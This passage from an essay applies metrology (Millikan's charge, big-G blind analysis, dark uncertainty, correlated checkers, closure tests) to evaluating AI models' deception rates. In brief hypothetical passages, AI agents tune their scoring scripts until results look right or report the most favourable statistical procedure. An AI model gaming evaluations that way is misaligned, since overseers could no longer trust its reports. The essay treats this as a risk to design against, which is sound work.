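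The physicist Richard Feynman told a better-known version of the story in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*, where he described a slow drift in which each new value was slightly higher than the one before. According to Feynman, experimenters who got a figure far above Millikan's looked for mistakes until they found some, while those who came close to it looked less hard. He gave no reference. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) tests the story against 17 published values. The table shows the measurements in that list up to 1935, leaving out a review article. The last column compares them with today's value, which has been exact by definition since 2019 and rounds to 1.602177.

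| Year | Experimenter | Method | Value (10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) | Difference from today's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drop | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 | −0.64% |
| 1917 | Millikan | Oil drop | 1.5920 ± 0.0032 | −0.64% |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-ray | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 | −0.61% |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-ray | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 | −0.21% |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-ray | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 | +0.06% |
| 1935 | Bäcklin | X-ray | 1.6028 ± 0.0008 | +0.04% |
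| 1935 | Bearden | X-ray | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 | +0.01% |
| 1935 | Söderman | X-ray | 1.6030 ± 0.0010 | +0.05% |

These values stay at Millikan's level until 1928 and reach the modern one by 1931, once the X-ray method had matured, rather than creeping upwards over decades. DuMond also remembered an open controversy between the two methods, which does not fit well with experimenters quietly adjusting their results. SciPython lists two oil-drop values for 1936, one 0.3% too high and the other 1.1% too low, and these do not fit a gradual climb either.

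The list contains only papers that SciPython's author could obtain, and we can't tell from published numbers how hard anyone looked for mistakes. Wadlund's result comes closest to Feynman's description. Wadlund used X-rays, which should have given a value about 0.6% above Millikan's, but got almost exactly Millikan's value. The result was off from the true value by about four times its stated error. Wadlund may have stopped checking when the result looked right, or an unrelated mistake may have produced the match by chance.

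After the controversy, DuMond and his colleague E. Richard Cohen looked for a set of constants that fitted all the best measurements. DuMond called the data of 1940 chaotic, and those of 1947 were already much more consistent. In 1951 the two published an electron charge of 1.601850 ± 0.000023, which is below today's value by about 14 times the stated uncertainty. DuMond's 1965 article mentions errors that physicists had since found in the data behind a 1955 adjustment. Most were experimental, but an important one was a wrong coefficient in the theory of the electron's magnetism. Like an error in the viscosity of air, an error in such a coefficient affects every calculation that uses it, however many laboratories supply the measurements.

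### The gravitational constant

Measurements of the gravitational constant, G, which sets the strength of the attraction between two masses, plainly conflict. CODATA, the international committee that recommends values for the constants, uses 16 determinations made with several kinds of apparatus. *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (Kumar, 2026) calculates Q for them, the measure of scatter used in the kilogram comparisons, with an allowance for experiments that share equipment. Q should average 15 but comes to 196. CODATA deals with the conflict by multiplying every uncertainty by 3.9, chosen so that no result deviates by more than twice its enlarged uncertainty. The Planck-constant data of 2017 also conflicted, but much less severely.

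One of the highest of the 16 values comes from a torsion balance at the BIPM in France. Four metal cylinders sit on a disk that hangs from a thin copper-beryllium strip, and four heavier cylinders stand on a carousel around it. The outer cylinders attract the inner ones and twist the strip. In "free" mode the experimenters measure the angle of the twist. In "servo" mode they apply voltages that hold the disk still, and calculate the torque from those voltages.

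*Another close look at "big G"* (Physics Today, 2013) reports that in 2001 the two modes agreed with each other but gave a notably higher G than the best earlier measurement. The BIPM rebuilt the balance, and its later result was again high, at (6.67554 ± 0.00016) × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². Agreement between the modes is reassuring about the angle and voltage measurements, but it does little to check the masses and distances, which are the same in both.

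NIST repeated this experiment instead of designing another, and the BIPM shipped the balance to Maryland in 2016. Scientific American's *One scientist’s 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity* reports that the NIST team replaced the hanging disk with one whose faces were exactly parallel, rewrote the control software and repeated the measurement with sapphire masses as well as copper ones. *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first replication of a high-precision measurement of G. A matching result would have been good evidence that the BIPM team had operated the balance correctly, but weaker evidence about G, because a flaw in the balance could have affected the results at both laboratories.

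Stephan Schlamminger, who led the work, worried that he might unconsciously steer the result towards the French value. He guarded against this with blind analysis, which NIST's account from April 2026 describes. A colleague, Patrick Abbott, subtracted a secret number from the measured masses of some of the cylinders and sealed the number in an envelope. Because the torque is proportional to the masses, understating one by 0.1% makes G come out about 0.1% too high. The team could still look for drifts and compare runs, but it could not tell how close its G was to anybody else's.

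In 2022 Schlamminger was about to open the envelope when he realized he had overlooked an effect of air pressure, so he postponed opening it. He opened it at a conference on 11 July 2024. The number inside had to be large and negative for his result to agree with the BIPM's, and it was negative but too large.

The team then spent almost two more years on the analysis, which was no longer blind. Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* gives the published result as 6.67387 ± 0.00038. That is 0.025% below the BIPM's published value, a difference of about four times their combined standard uncertainty, although NIST gives the difference as 0.0235%. The abstract in NIST's publication database has a different result, 6.67366 ± 0.00020, so the value and its uncertainty may have changed between drafts. Both results are clearly below the BIPM's.

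NIST's announcement calls the copper and sapphire results virtually identical. At the precision of the experiment they are not. Kumar lists the four values, one for each material in each mode:

| Masses | Servo mode | Free mode |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 6.673642 | 6.674021 |
| Sapphire | 6.672637 | 6.673636 |

Their Q is 25, where 3 would be average. Kumar also found that the difference in torque between the two modes was nearly the same for copper and sapphire, at about 1.9 trillionths of a newton metre. If one mode had a calibration error of a fixed percentage, the difference would be larger for copper, which is denser and produces more than twice the torque of sapphire. The nearly constant difference instead suggests a small unwanted torque in one or both modes. Kumar had only four data points and treated their errors as independent, although they come from one apparatus.

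The NIST team found one unwanted torque of similar size. A slight temperature difference can make the gas left in the vacuum chamber push on the balance. Schlamminger told The Debrief (*Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade*) that the BIPM's uncertainty budget did not include this effect. Nobody knows enough about temperatures and pressures in the French laboratory to correct for it now, and he estimates that it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. It is still unclear which of the two results is closer to the truth.

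### What blinding can and cannot prevent

A shared input, such as an incorrect value for the viscosity of air, and the stopping habit that Feynman described can both make results agree on a wrong value, but in different ways. With a shared input, several experiments take the same wrong number, formula or sample from one source, and each can be otherwise free of mistakes.

The second mechanism works even if every correction is valid. Suppose the accepted value of a constant is 90 and the true value is 100. An experimenter's apparatus has two faults, one that adds 6 and one that subtracts 6, so the first result is 100. This looks too high, so the experimenter searches for a fault, finds the one that adds 6 and corrects the result to 94. That is close to the accepted value, so the experimenter stops searching, with the other fault still in place. If the experimenter had found the other fault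 first, the result would have risen to 106 and the search would have continued. Later experimenters who see both 90 and 94 in the literature have even more reason to accept a result in the low nineties.

Blinding stops this because the experimenter doesn't know whether the current result is 94 or 106, and has to decide on other grounds whether the checks are complete. In 2022 Schlamminger delayed because of a physical effect he had missed, without knowing whether it would move his result toward or away from the French value. The CIPM rule that a pilot laboratory must not reveal the size or direction of a discrepancy serves the same purpose.

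Blinding would not have corrected Millikan's error, which came from a wrong value for the viscosity of air. If he had hidden the voltage calibration from himself until he had measured the last drop, his value for the electron's charge would still have been 0.6% too low.

The same limits apply to the agent that wrote its own script for scoring deception. Someone could give it the original and retrained models' replies without saying which were which, and require a final version of the script before telling it. The agent then couldn't keep debugging until the retrained model's deception rate fell and then stop. The blinding could fail if the retrained model's replies were noticeably longer, because the agent might guess which were which. Even successful blinding wouldn't fix a script that counts truncated replies as honest, because that error doesn't depend on the labels.

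### How the errors came to light

The errors in the electron charge were eventually corrected, though not by repeating the same experiment. A new method showed that something was wrong, and a new input then helped to explain it. Gunnar Kellström's paper on the viscosity of air gave one of the two oil-drop values from 1936, the one that was 0.3% too high, with an error bar that nearly reaches today's value. Greater precision exposed the smaller error in the 1951 figure. For the gravitational constant, a second team in a different laboratory found the gas effect, but the disagreement remains.

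The reply also relies on a biased sample, because the historical record contains only the errors that somebody found. A surprise index cannot detect a mistake that the old and new measurements share.

Physicists also had the advantage that known equations connect the electron's charge to its mass, the Planck constant and other quantities, so a wrong value for one of them conflicts with the others. DuMond drew diagrams to locate such conflicts. Researchers have no comparable set of equations connecting a model's deception rate to anything else they measure.

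Even with that advantage, 23 years passed between Millikan's 1913 paper and his concession. The electron's charge stayed the same, so a late correction was still useful. A correction to a model's deception rate is much less useful if it comes after the company has replaced the model.

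## What the mathematics lets agreement prove

If ten laboratories had repeated Millikan's experiment with his value for the viscosity of air, averaging their results would not have removed his error. Statisticians can work out which errors a comparison exposes and how much confidence a given amount of agreement deserves. Both depend on how much of their error the participants share.

### Estimating the errors that nobody listed

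The weighted mean used for the kilogram relies on the laboratories' stated uncertainties. Toman and Possolo (2009) point out in *Laboratory Effects Models for Interlaboratory Comparisons* that results often scatter much more widely than the stated uncertainties can explain. This excess is called dark uncertainty, and the statistician Amanda Koepke likens it to dark matter because it appears only when someone compares the results.

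The Consultative Committee for Thermometry (CCT) covers it with what statisticians call a random-effects model, which the CCT Working Group for Key Comparisons' *Guide to the Analysis of CCT Key Comparison Results* (2026) describes:

xᵢ = μ + λᵢ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the result of laboratory i and μ is the true value. The measurement error εᵢ has the standard deviation uᵢ that the laboratory states. The laboratory effect λᵢ is the laboratory's persistent tendency to read high or low for reasons missing from its uncertainty budget. The model treats these effects as independent, with mean zero and standard deviation τ, which is the dark uncertainty. A laboratory can have the same bias for years. The effect is "random" only in the sense that its size is unknown and is described by a probability distribution.

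A common way to estimate τ is the DerSimonian-Laird procedure, which comes from the analysis of clinical trials. It starts from Q, the measure of scatter used for the kilogram, and the usual weights wᵢ = 1/uᵢ²:

τ² = (Q − (n − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)

If Q is smaller than n − 1, the procedure sets τ to zero. Otherwise it recalculates the mean with weights of 1/(uᵢ² + τ²). The standard uncertainty of this mean is one divided by the square root of the sum of the new weights.

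Suppose five AI agents write their own scripts for the deception example and test the same two models on large samples of prompts. They report cuts in the deception rate of 4.0, 4.5, 7.0, 7.5 and 8.0 points, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.5. The mean is 6.2, and the squared deviations from it add up to 13.3, so Q is 13.3/0.25, or 53.2, compared with an expected value of 4. Each weight is 4, so the denominator is 20 − 80/20 = 16. This gives τ² = (53.2 − 4)/16 = 3.075, and τ is about 1.75 points. The uncertainty of the mean rises from 0.5/√5, or 0.22, to √((0.25 + 3.075)/5), or 0.82.

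Without dark uncertainty, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 5.8 to 6.6 points and would contain none of the five results. With it, the interval runs from 4.6 to 7.8. That is still too narrow, because the procedure does not account for the uncertainty in estimating τ from only five results. Allowing for that uncertainty widens the interval to between 3.9 and 8.5. The data are compatible with any τ from about 1.0 to 5.2.

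The five results also fall into two groups, with nothing near 6.2. Perhaps two agents left truncated replies out and three counted them as honest. The mean would then average two different measurands. Somebody has to read the scripts to find this out, because five evenly spread results could produce the same value of τ. The thermometry guide would not allow anyone to discard the two lower results just because they are in the minority, without a substantive reason such as an incorrect calibration.

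The new weights limit the influence of an overconfident participant. If the agent that found 4.0 had claimed an uncertainty of 0.1, it would have 86% of the weight in an ordinary weighted mean and pull the result down to 4.4. In the random-effects calculation, it would have 21% of the weight, and the mean would stay at 6.2.

The procedure misses some conflicts, as the consistency test does. It estimates zero dark uncertainty for the full set of 2019 kilogram results, but would estimate about 23 µg for the conflicting Canadian and German results alone, nearly twice the uncertainty either laboratory stated.

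Perfect consistency is rare in thermometry too. Of the eleven comparisons the guide classifies, only one had consistent results throughout. Seven had slightly too much scatter, and three had outliers. The analysts used the DerSimonian-Laird procedure only for the 2021 comparison.

### Choosing the calculation before or after seeing the results

The CCT Working Group for Key Comparisons objects to the CIPM rule that the protocol should fix the method of calculation in advance. It argues that nobody can choose a suitable statistical model before seeing whether the results are consistent, symmetrical or full of outliers. The objection is statistically sound, but choosing the method after seeing the results brings back the risk of favouritism that a fixed method avoids.

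*Valuable Advices on Comparison Rules for Unambiguous Evaluation of Measurement Results* (Härtig and Kniel, 2012) gives an example based on gear measurements. Six participants report −1.5, 1.5, −2.5, −2.0, −0.5 and −1.5 micrometres, with very different uncertainties. The simple mean is −1.1, the median −1.5 and the weighted mean −2.1. A participant passes if its deviation from the reference value is no larger than the expanded uncertainty of that deviation.

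Their table of verdicts contains two mistakes. It applies a formula that holds only for the weighted mean to all three averages, and it appears to use 0 for the median, so a participant whose result equals the median fails. Recalculating the verdicts still supports their main point, because the participant with −2.0 ± 0.5 passes easily against the weighted mean and fails against the simple mean. Härtig and Kniel add that participants already argue over the method during planning, because each prefers one that will make its own result look good.

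Possolo (2021), in *CIPM MRA-G-11 v1.2*, offers a compromise in which participants agree beforehand how they will choose a method, then choose it once the results are in. NIST's Decision Tree, a web application, works roughly this way. It tests the results for consistency, symmetry and a normal distribution, then recommends a procedure, which the user can override. An AI agent could run every procedure in seconds and report the most favourable one, so a company that relies on agents would do better to make the recommendation binding. Mana (2021), in *Interlaboratory consensus building*, notes that metrologists still debate how to judge participants when some have understated their uncertainties.

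### What ten checkers are worth

The random-effects model assumes that one laboratory's bias is unrelated to another's. Agents that run on the same language model, or read the same flawed definition of deception, may well have related biases.

Let n checkers each make an error with variance σ², and let the correlation between any two errors be ρ. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and at 1 they are identical. The error of the mean is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of the sum contains n terms of σ², one for each checker, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives

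variance of the mean = σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

For independent checkers it would be σ²/n. The correlated checkers are therefore worth

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ten checkers and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. As n grows, the figure approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of checkers is worth more than two.

| Correlation between errors | 3 checkers | 10 checkers | 100 checkers | Upper limit |
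|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The limit arises because each error can be split into a common part, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging reduces the private parts but leaves the common part unchanged, just as reading the grocer's scale 1,600 times could not reduce the uncertainty of the test weight.

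Correlation also makes the checkers look more reliable than they are, because the error they share doesn't show up in the differences between their results. Suppose each of ten checkers has an error of about 2 points and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Their results will have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points around their own mean, and someone who assumes the checkers are independent will calculate the uncertainty of that mean as 1.4/√10, or 0.45. The actual uncertainty is 1.5. If the correlation rises to 0.9, the apparent uncertainty drops to 0.2 while the actual uncertainty rises to 1.9.

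An unusually small Q can sometimes reveal the correlation. When the stated uncertainties are right and include the common part, Q averages (n − 1)(1 − ρ) instead of n − 1, or 4.5 instead of 9 in this example. However, Q is also small when participants overstate their uncertainties. If participants are unaware of the common error, they will leave it out of their stated uncertainties, and Q will look normal.

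Adding one independent checker helps more than adding any number of correlated ones. Ten checkers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent checkers, and adding infinitely many more like them raises that figure only to 2. Adding one checker of the same quality to the original ten, with errors unrelated to theirs, raises it to 2.8 if the analyst knows which checker is independent and weights it accordingly. A plain average of all eleven gives only about 2.2.

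Metrologists sometimes remove a known dependence before they calculate anything. The thermometry guide gives traceability through another participant as a good reason to leave a result out of the reference value, an explicit rule that CIPM's general guidelines lack. In a comparison of humidity standards, the analysts left out one participant's results at the three highest temperatures for this reason. The dependence between AI agents is rarely written down, so somebody has to measure their correlation on questions with known answers.

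### The three-cornered hat

So far we have assumed that every checker is equally good. To find out which of several instruments is best, metrologists normally compare each with a better one. People who work with atomic clocks often have no better clock. In 1974, Gray and Allan described a way to estimate each clock's stability without one in *A Method for Estimating the Frequency Stability of an Individual Oscillator*. The method, which became known as the three-cornered hat, needs at least three clocks.

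Let V_A, V_B and V_C be the error variances of clocks A, B and C. Nobody can observe these directly, but anyone can record the differences between two clocks over time and calculate their variance. If the errors are independent, the variance of a difference is the sum of the two clocks' variances:

V_AB = V_A + V_B
V_AC = V_A + V_C
V_BC = V_B + V_C

These are three equations with three unknowns. Adding the two that contain V_A and subtracting the third gives

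V_A = (V_AB + V_AC − V_BC) / 2,

and the formulas for B and C follow the same pattern.

The method can assess a clock better than any available for comparison. Gray and Allan simulated 800 days of readings from eight caesium clocks, one of which was about ten times as stable as the others from one day to the next. They combined the estimates from all 21 groups of three that contained this clock and came very close to its true stability, which they knew from the simulation. A poor set of comparison clocks made the estimate noisier but did not bias it.

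Gray and Allan did not regard the need for independent errors as a serious limitation. They argued that anyone who cares enough about a clock to measure its stability has probably isolated it from its surroundings. In *Characterization of Frequency Standard Instability by Estimation of Their Covariance Matrix*, however, Tavella and Premoli applied the method to three commercial caesium clocks that had run in Turin throughout 1987. The estimates were plausible for periods of up to ten days, but for 30 days and more, one clock's variance came out negative, which is impossible. By then metrologists had found several cases of correlated clocks, mostly caused by shared conditions such as room temperature.

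A correlation between A and B is more dangerous when the results still look plausible. Let all three clocks have an error variance of 1, and let the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.8 while C is independent of both. The variance of the difference between A and B is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, and each of the other two differences has a variance of 2. The method gives

V_A = (0.4 + 2 − 2) / 2 = 0.2
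V_B = (0.4 + 2 − 2) / 2 = 0.2
V_C = (2 + 2 − 0.4) / 2 = 1.8.

The three clocks are equally good, but the independent one, C, appears to have nine times the error variance of the others. A weighted mean based on these figures would give C about 5% of the weight, although the optimal weight is 47%. The mean's standard uncertainty would appear to be 0.31 but would actually be 0.90, hardly better than that of a single clock.

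None of the estimates here is negative, so the analyst gets no warning. A's estimate is its true variance minus its covariance with B, so it is negative only if the covariance is larger, which cannot happen when the clocks are equally good. If B's true variance were 4 instead of 1, A's estimate would be 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the analyst would know that something was wrong. But a negative estimate can have causes other than correlation. *Three-Cornered Hat Method via GPS Common-View Comparisons*, by Luna, Pérez and colleagues, reports one for a clock in Buenos Aires compared by satellite with two clocks at other institutes. They thought correlation unlikely because the clocks were in different buildings, and suggested that one clock might be much better than the others or that they had too few readings over long periods.

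Atmospheric scientists use the same method to compare satellites, weather balloons and computer models. Rieckh and Anthes (2018), in *Evaluating two methods of estimating error variances using simulated data sets*, tested it on 1,460 humidity profiles to which they had added errors of known size. A small correlation between the errors in two of the three data sets had a limited effect on the estimates. When the correlation was about 0.2, the method underestimated the standard deviations of those errors by 9% and 12% and overestimated that of the independent data set's errors by 8%. When it was about 0.45, the underestimates were 18% and 37% and the overestimate was about 15%.

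They also give a formula for constant biases, which matter here because atmospheric scientists average the squared differences themselves. If the three data sets have biases b_A, b_B and b_C, the estimate for A changes by

(b_A − b_B) × (b_A − b_C).

When only A is biased, by 3 points, the estimate for A rises by 9, as it should. When A and B are both 3 points too high and C is correct, the estimates for A and B do not change and the estimate for C rises by 9, so the method attributes the bias of A and B to the only unbiased participant. When all three are 3 points too high, no estimate changes.

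Tavella and Premoli tried to drop the assumption of independence. This leaves six unknowns, three variances and three correlations, but still only three equations. They chose the solution with the least overall correlation among those without impossible values. That is a reasonable way to fill a gap in the data, but it doesn't change the result in the example with variances of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.8, because those values are possible without any correlation.

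A fourth clock, D, allows a partial check. If all errors are independent, V_AB + V_CD, V_AC + V_BD and V_AD + V_BC must be equal. If each clock's error has a variance of 1 and only the errors of A and B are correlated, with a correlation of 0.8, the first sum is 2.4 and the other two are 4. The analyst can then tell that a pair is correlated, but not whether it is A and B or C and D. If all four clocks are equally correlated, the three sums are again equal, so the check cannot detect the correlation.

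### Right-or-wrong verdicts

Many checks of research produce a verdict instead of a number, such as whether a script contains a serious error. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how often each of several observers is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. Their example was doctors assessing the same patients.

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each item has a true category and that each checker has fixed error rates for each category. The calculation starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's. It estimates each checker's error rates by comparing their verdicts with these answers, then revises the answers by giving more weight to the checkers that seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the figures stop changing. The crucial assumption is that, among items in the same true category, one checker's mistake doesn't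 make another's more likely.

A simple case shows how the model gets accuracy out of agreement. Let half of the scripts contain an error, and let each checker be equally accurate on good and bad scripts. If checker A is right with probability p_A, define a_A = 2p_A − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If A and B agree on a share P_AB of the scripts, define c_AB = 2P_AB − 1. For independent mistakes c_AB = a_A × a_B, and with three checkers

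a_A = √(c_AB × c_AC / c_BC).

Three checkers that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time will agree in pairs on 74%, 66% and 62% of the scripts, and the formula recovers the three accuracies exactly from those rates.

Now suppose all three are right 80% of the time, but A and B tend to make the same mistakes. They are both wrong on 16% of the scripts, instead of the 4% expected if they were independent, so they agree on 92%. C agrees with each of them on 68%. The formula gives an estimated accuracy of 96% for A and B and 70% for C, so the independent checker looks worst, as it did with the clocks.

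The effect on individual verdicts is larger. When A and B agree and C disagrees, the model gives a 99.6% probability that A and B are right. They are actually right only 54% of the time, because C disagrees largely on the scripts where A and B share a mistake. A company that dismissed C's objections would discard its best information about those scripts.

The data also cannot rule out that every checker is usually wrong. If each checker reversed every verdict, all the rates of agreement would stay the same, but an accuracy of 80% would become 20%. Users of the model therefore have to assume that most checkers do better than guessing. This assumption is normally safe for trained doctors, but less safe when a subtle flaw makes a bad script look better than a good one.

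### An error that everyone shares

All these methods fail in the same way when an error is common to every participant. In the random-effects model, let every result contain an additional error b:

xᵢ = (μ + b) + λᵢ + εᵢ

The true value and the common error appear in the results only as a sum. A true gain of 6 points with no common error produces the same results as a true gain of 3 points with a common error of 3 points, so no calculation from the results can distinguish the two cases. Adding participants does not help, because each new result contains the same sum.

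If a shared set of faulty prompts inflated every agent's gain by 3 points, the five correct gains would be 1.0, 1.5, 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0. The mean would fall from 6.2 to 3.2, but Q, the dark uncertainty and the differences between the agents would stay the same.

In the third of its six principles for analysing comparisons, the CCT Working Group for Key Comparisons notes that no statistical procedure that relies on the data alone can detect whether all the measured values tend to be too high or too low. It therefore asks for methods that scientists understand well enough to believe that the results, as a group, centre on the true value, and for laboratories that have done well in earlier comparisons. Good earlier results show that a laboratory is competent, but those comparisons would also have missed a shared error. The reason to believe that the results centre on the true value therefore has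 to come from studying the methods themselves.

When independently written scripts give the same gain, it is still unlikely that any one of them has a large error of its own, such as a typing mistake, a mislabelled file or a bug that only one agent introduced. According to the guide, the differences between participants remain informative even if all the participants are biased. An error shared by only some participants can also show up if their results differ as a group from the rest, as results from laboratories with silicon spheres might differ from those from laboratories with Kibble balances. Finding an error common to all participants requires outside information, such as a test case with a known answer.

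### Does a reference value estimate the truth?

Because of this limit, metrologists disagree about what the reference value of a comparison means. The international arrangement under which national institutes recognize one another's measurements treats it as a close approximation, in most cases, to the true value in SI units. CIPM's guidelines also describe it as close to the true value of the measurand.

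Most people who ran the thermometry comparisons were more cautious. The thermometry guide collects statements from eleven reports, seven of which limit the meaning of the reference value in some way. One calls it a common baseline for comparing the laboratories, another a computational tool, and a third states that it "has no physical meaning". The report on the first comparison of water triple-point cells, which hold water at the temperature where ice, liquid and vapour coexist, says that its reference value is clearly not the best possible approximation of the true value. Three reports do not discuss the question. In the remaining comparison, the participants decided not to calculate a reference value. Five of the sixteen wanted one but withdrew their objections so that the report could be published.

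Two laboratories can be compared without a reference value because the difference between their results, xᵢ − xⱼ, does not depend on one. A customer who wants to know whether calibrations from Canada and Germany are interchangeable needs only this difference and its uncertainty. Any error common to both laboratories cancels out of the difference.

The guide nevertheless rejects the view that the reference value is only a baseline. It defines the reference value as the best estimate of the measurand's true value that the comparison's measurements allow. Thermometers used in these comparisons follow a 1990 scale that assigns fixed temperatures to certain physical events. The freezing point of pure indium, for example, is 429.7485 kelvin by definition. The laboratories' results differ because their indium is not equally pure and their furnaces heat it differently. The guide's argument depends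 on taking the measurand to be the freezing point of ideal indium, measured by the procedure that the scale prescribes. Pooling the laboratories' results then gives the most likely position of this ideal point.

The conclusion follows only if the laboratories' departures from the ideal balance out, which is the assumption in the third principle. This assumption can fail because dissolved impurities lower the triple point of water, so the mean of a group of slightly impure cells will be too cold. In that case, the older reports describe the reference value more accurately than the new definition does.

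The philosopher Eran Tal has examined the same problem in the measurement of time and takes a position between the two. The standard second is defined by the radiation of an undisturbed caesium atom, which no real clock contains. Each laboratory therefore uses a theoretical model of its clock to estimate how far heat, magnetic fields and other disturbances shift the frequency, and corrects for them. In *How Accurate Is the Standard Second?* (2011), Tal argued that metrologists assess the clocks' accuracy by comparing these models. After correction, the clocks should agree to within the uncertainties the models predict. In *Making Time* (2016), he added that standardizing a quantity also involves a kind of legislation. Metrologists make rules for applying the concept of a second to actual clocks, and they adjust both the rules and the clocks until the network is stable. On this account, the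 stability is partly a discovery about nature and partly a result of the rules. The consensus value for the kilogram fits this account because it combines a measured average with an agreed limit of 5 µg on changes.

Tal's account explains why agreement between primary standards is more than a convention, since clocks built and modelled in different ways could easily have disagreed. Agreement still cannot rule out a shared error, because laboratories that all applied the same mistaken correction would also agree. On Tal's account, the strength of agreement as evidence also depends on how good the models of the individual clocks are. No one has a comparably detailed theory of how an evaluation script departs from an ideal measurement of deception.

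The meaning of the five agents' combined result therefore depends heavily on the written definition. If "deception rate" means the share of false statements under a specified scoring procedure, and all five agents follow that procedure, their combined result may estimate it well. That share may or may not also reflect the model's tendency to mislead people. Thermometry had a similar problem. The 1990 temperature scale was meant to match thermodynamic temperature, the quantity that appears in the laws of physics, as closely as the measurements of the time allowed. Physicists have since found significant differences between the two by measuring thermodynamic temperature directly with better methods. Comparing thermometers calibrated on the 1990 scale could not have revealed those differences.

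## Closure tests, and how to apply them to evaluation code

To find an error that every participant shares, metrologists need information from outside the comparison, but it doesn't have to come from a better instrument. For example, the angles around a point always add up to 360 degrees. A closure test checks results against something the tester knows in advance, such as this total, a symmetry or a planted answer. *Self-Calibration* (Evans, Hocken and Estler, 1996) surveys methods for measuring mechanical parts accurately without a separately calibrated reference object. Software testers have developed similar checks, some of which also work on evaluation code.

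### Angles that must add up to 360 degrees

Suppose four lines run outwards from a point, roughly at right angles, and an instrument measures the four angles between neighbouring lines. The readings differ from 90 degrees by +5, −2, +4 and +1 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). They add up to 360 degrees and 8 arcseconds, but the true angles add up to exactly 360 degrees. If the instrument adds the same error to every reading, that error must be 8/4 = 2 arcseconds. Subtracting it leaves deviations of +3, −4, +2 and −1 arcseconds, which add up to zero.

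In general, let aᵢ be the deviation of angle i from its nominal size, e the instrument's constant error and n the number of angles. Each reading then deviates by mᵢ = aᵢ + e. The true deviations must add up to zero, so adding up the readings leaves only the error:

Σmᵢ = n × e, and therefore e = Σmᵢ / n.

Estler (1998), in *Uncertainty Analysis for Angle Calibrations Using Circle Closure*, calculated the accuracy of this method. If each reading has an independent random uncertainty u₀, the uncertainty of e is u₀/√n, and that of each corrected angle is u₀ × √((n − 1)/n). With four angles, these are 50% and 87% of u₀. Each angle gains little because the total is one constraint shared by all the angles.

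Estler also describes a version for two indexing tables, turntables that lock at fixed angles. One table sits on top of the other, and neither has to be more accurate. The operator turns the lower table forward by one step and the upper table back by one step. A mirror on top should then face the same way as before, and any small change in its angle is the difference between the two steps. For tables with three positions each, comparing every step of one with every step of the other gives nine differences from which to find six unknown deviations.

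The nine differences alone cannot determine the six deviations, because adding the same amount to all six would leave every difference unchanged. For the same reason, comparing laboratories cannot reveal an error common to all of them. However, the three steps of each table must add up to a full circle, and only one set of deviations meets this condition. The tables therefore calibrate each other, with an uncertainty of about 0.48 u₀ for each deviation.

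The method assumes that the instrument has the same error in every reading. Errors of +4, 0, +4 and 0 arcseconds would also add up to 8, but subtracting 2 from each reading would leave every angle wrong by 2. Errors of +3, −3, +3 and −3 would add up to zero, so the test would not detect them.

### Turning the instrument round

Bricklayers use a different trick with a spirit level. They read it, turn it end for end and read it again in the same place. If the wall slopes by s and the level has an error of e, the first reading is s + e and the second is s − e. Readings of 3 and 1 millimetres per metre therefore mean that the wall slopes by 2 and the level is off by 1. In all reversal methods, the error changes sign and the quantity of interest does not, according to Cutting Tool Engineering's *Reversal techniques in measurement* (2014).

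Everything else has to stay the same. In the article's main example, a machinist uses a granite square to check whether two motions of a machine tool are at right angles. After turning the square over, the machinist must measure along the same line and on the same side of the square. Otherwise the two readings contain different errors, which do not cancel.

Opticians need a variant of this idea because a surface can look flat when it merely fits the one they compare it with. A shallow dome fits a matching bowl perfectly. University of Arizona's *Absolute Measurements* (2016) therefore prescribes at least three surfaces, compared in pairs. Let A, B and C be the heights of the bulges at their centres, with a minus sign for a hollow. When two surfaces face each other, the optician observes the sum of their bulges, so

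A = [(A + B) + (A + C) − (B + C)] / 2.

The algebra is the same as for the three-cornered hat, but here it also exposes a shared error. If all three surfaces are domes 50 nanometres high, the measurement for each pair is 100 nanometres, and the formula gives 50 for each surface. Because the surfaces face one another, their shared errors add instead of cancelling as they do in a key comparison.

### What turning and adding cannot find

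Length has no counterpart to the full circle. In *A self-calibration scheme to monitor long-term changes in linear and rotary axis* (2022), Onishi, Ibaraki and colleagues used a touch probe and an uncalibrated cylinder to separate the errors of a machine tool's turntable from those of its straight-line motions. They still had to measure the positioning error of one straight-line motion with an object of known length. They explain that self-calibration can determine how round a part is, but not its mean diameter unless the sensors' positions are known exactly.

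Angle measurements also need a scale. If the instrument that measures the mirror's tilt reads 1% too high, every deviation comes out 1% too large, and the deviations still add up to zero. They are only a few arcseconds, so the error is a few hundredths of an arcsecond. A 1% error in a one-metre length would be a centimetre.

An error can also have the same symmetry as the test. Estler, Evans and Shao (1997), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Multiposition Form Error Metrology*, analysed a test of how much a spindle wobbles as it turns. A sensor next to a ball on the spindle picks up both the wobble and the ball's unevenness. The operator repeats the test with the ball in N equally spaced positions and averages the results, which removes all the unevenness except patterns that repeat N, 2N, 3N and so on times around the ball.

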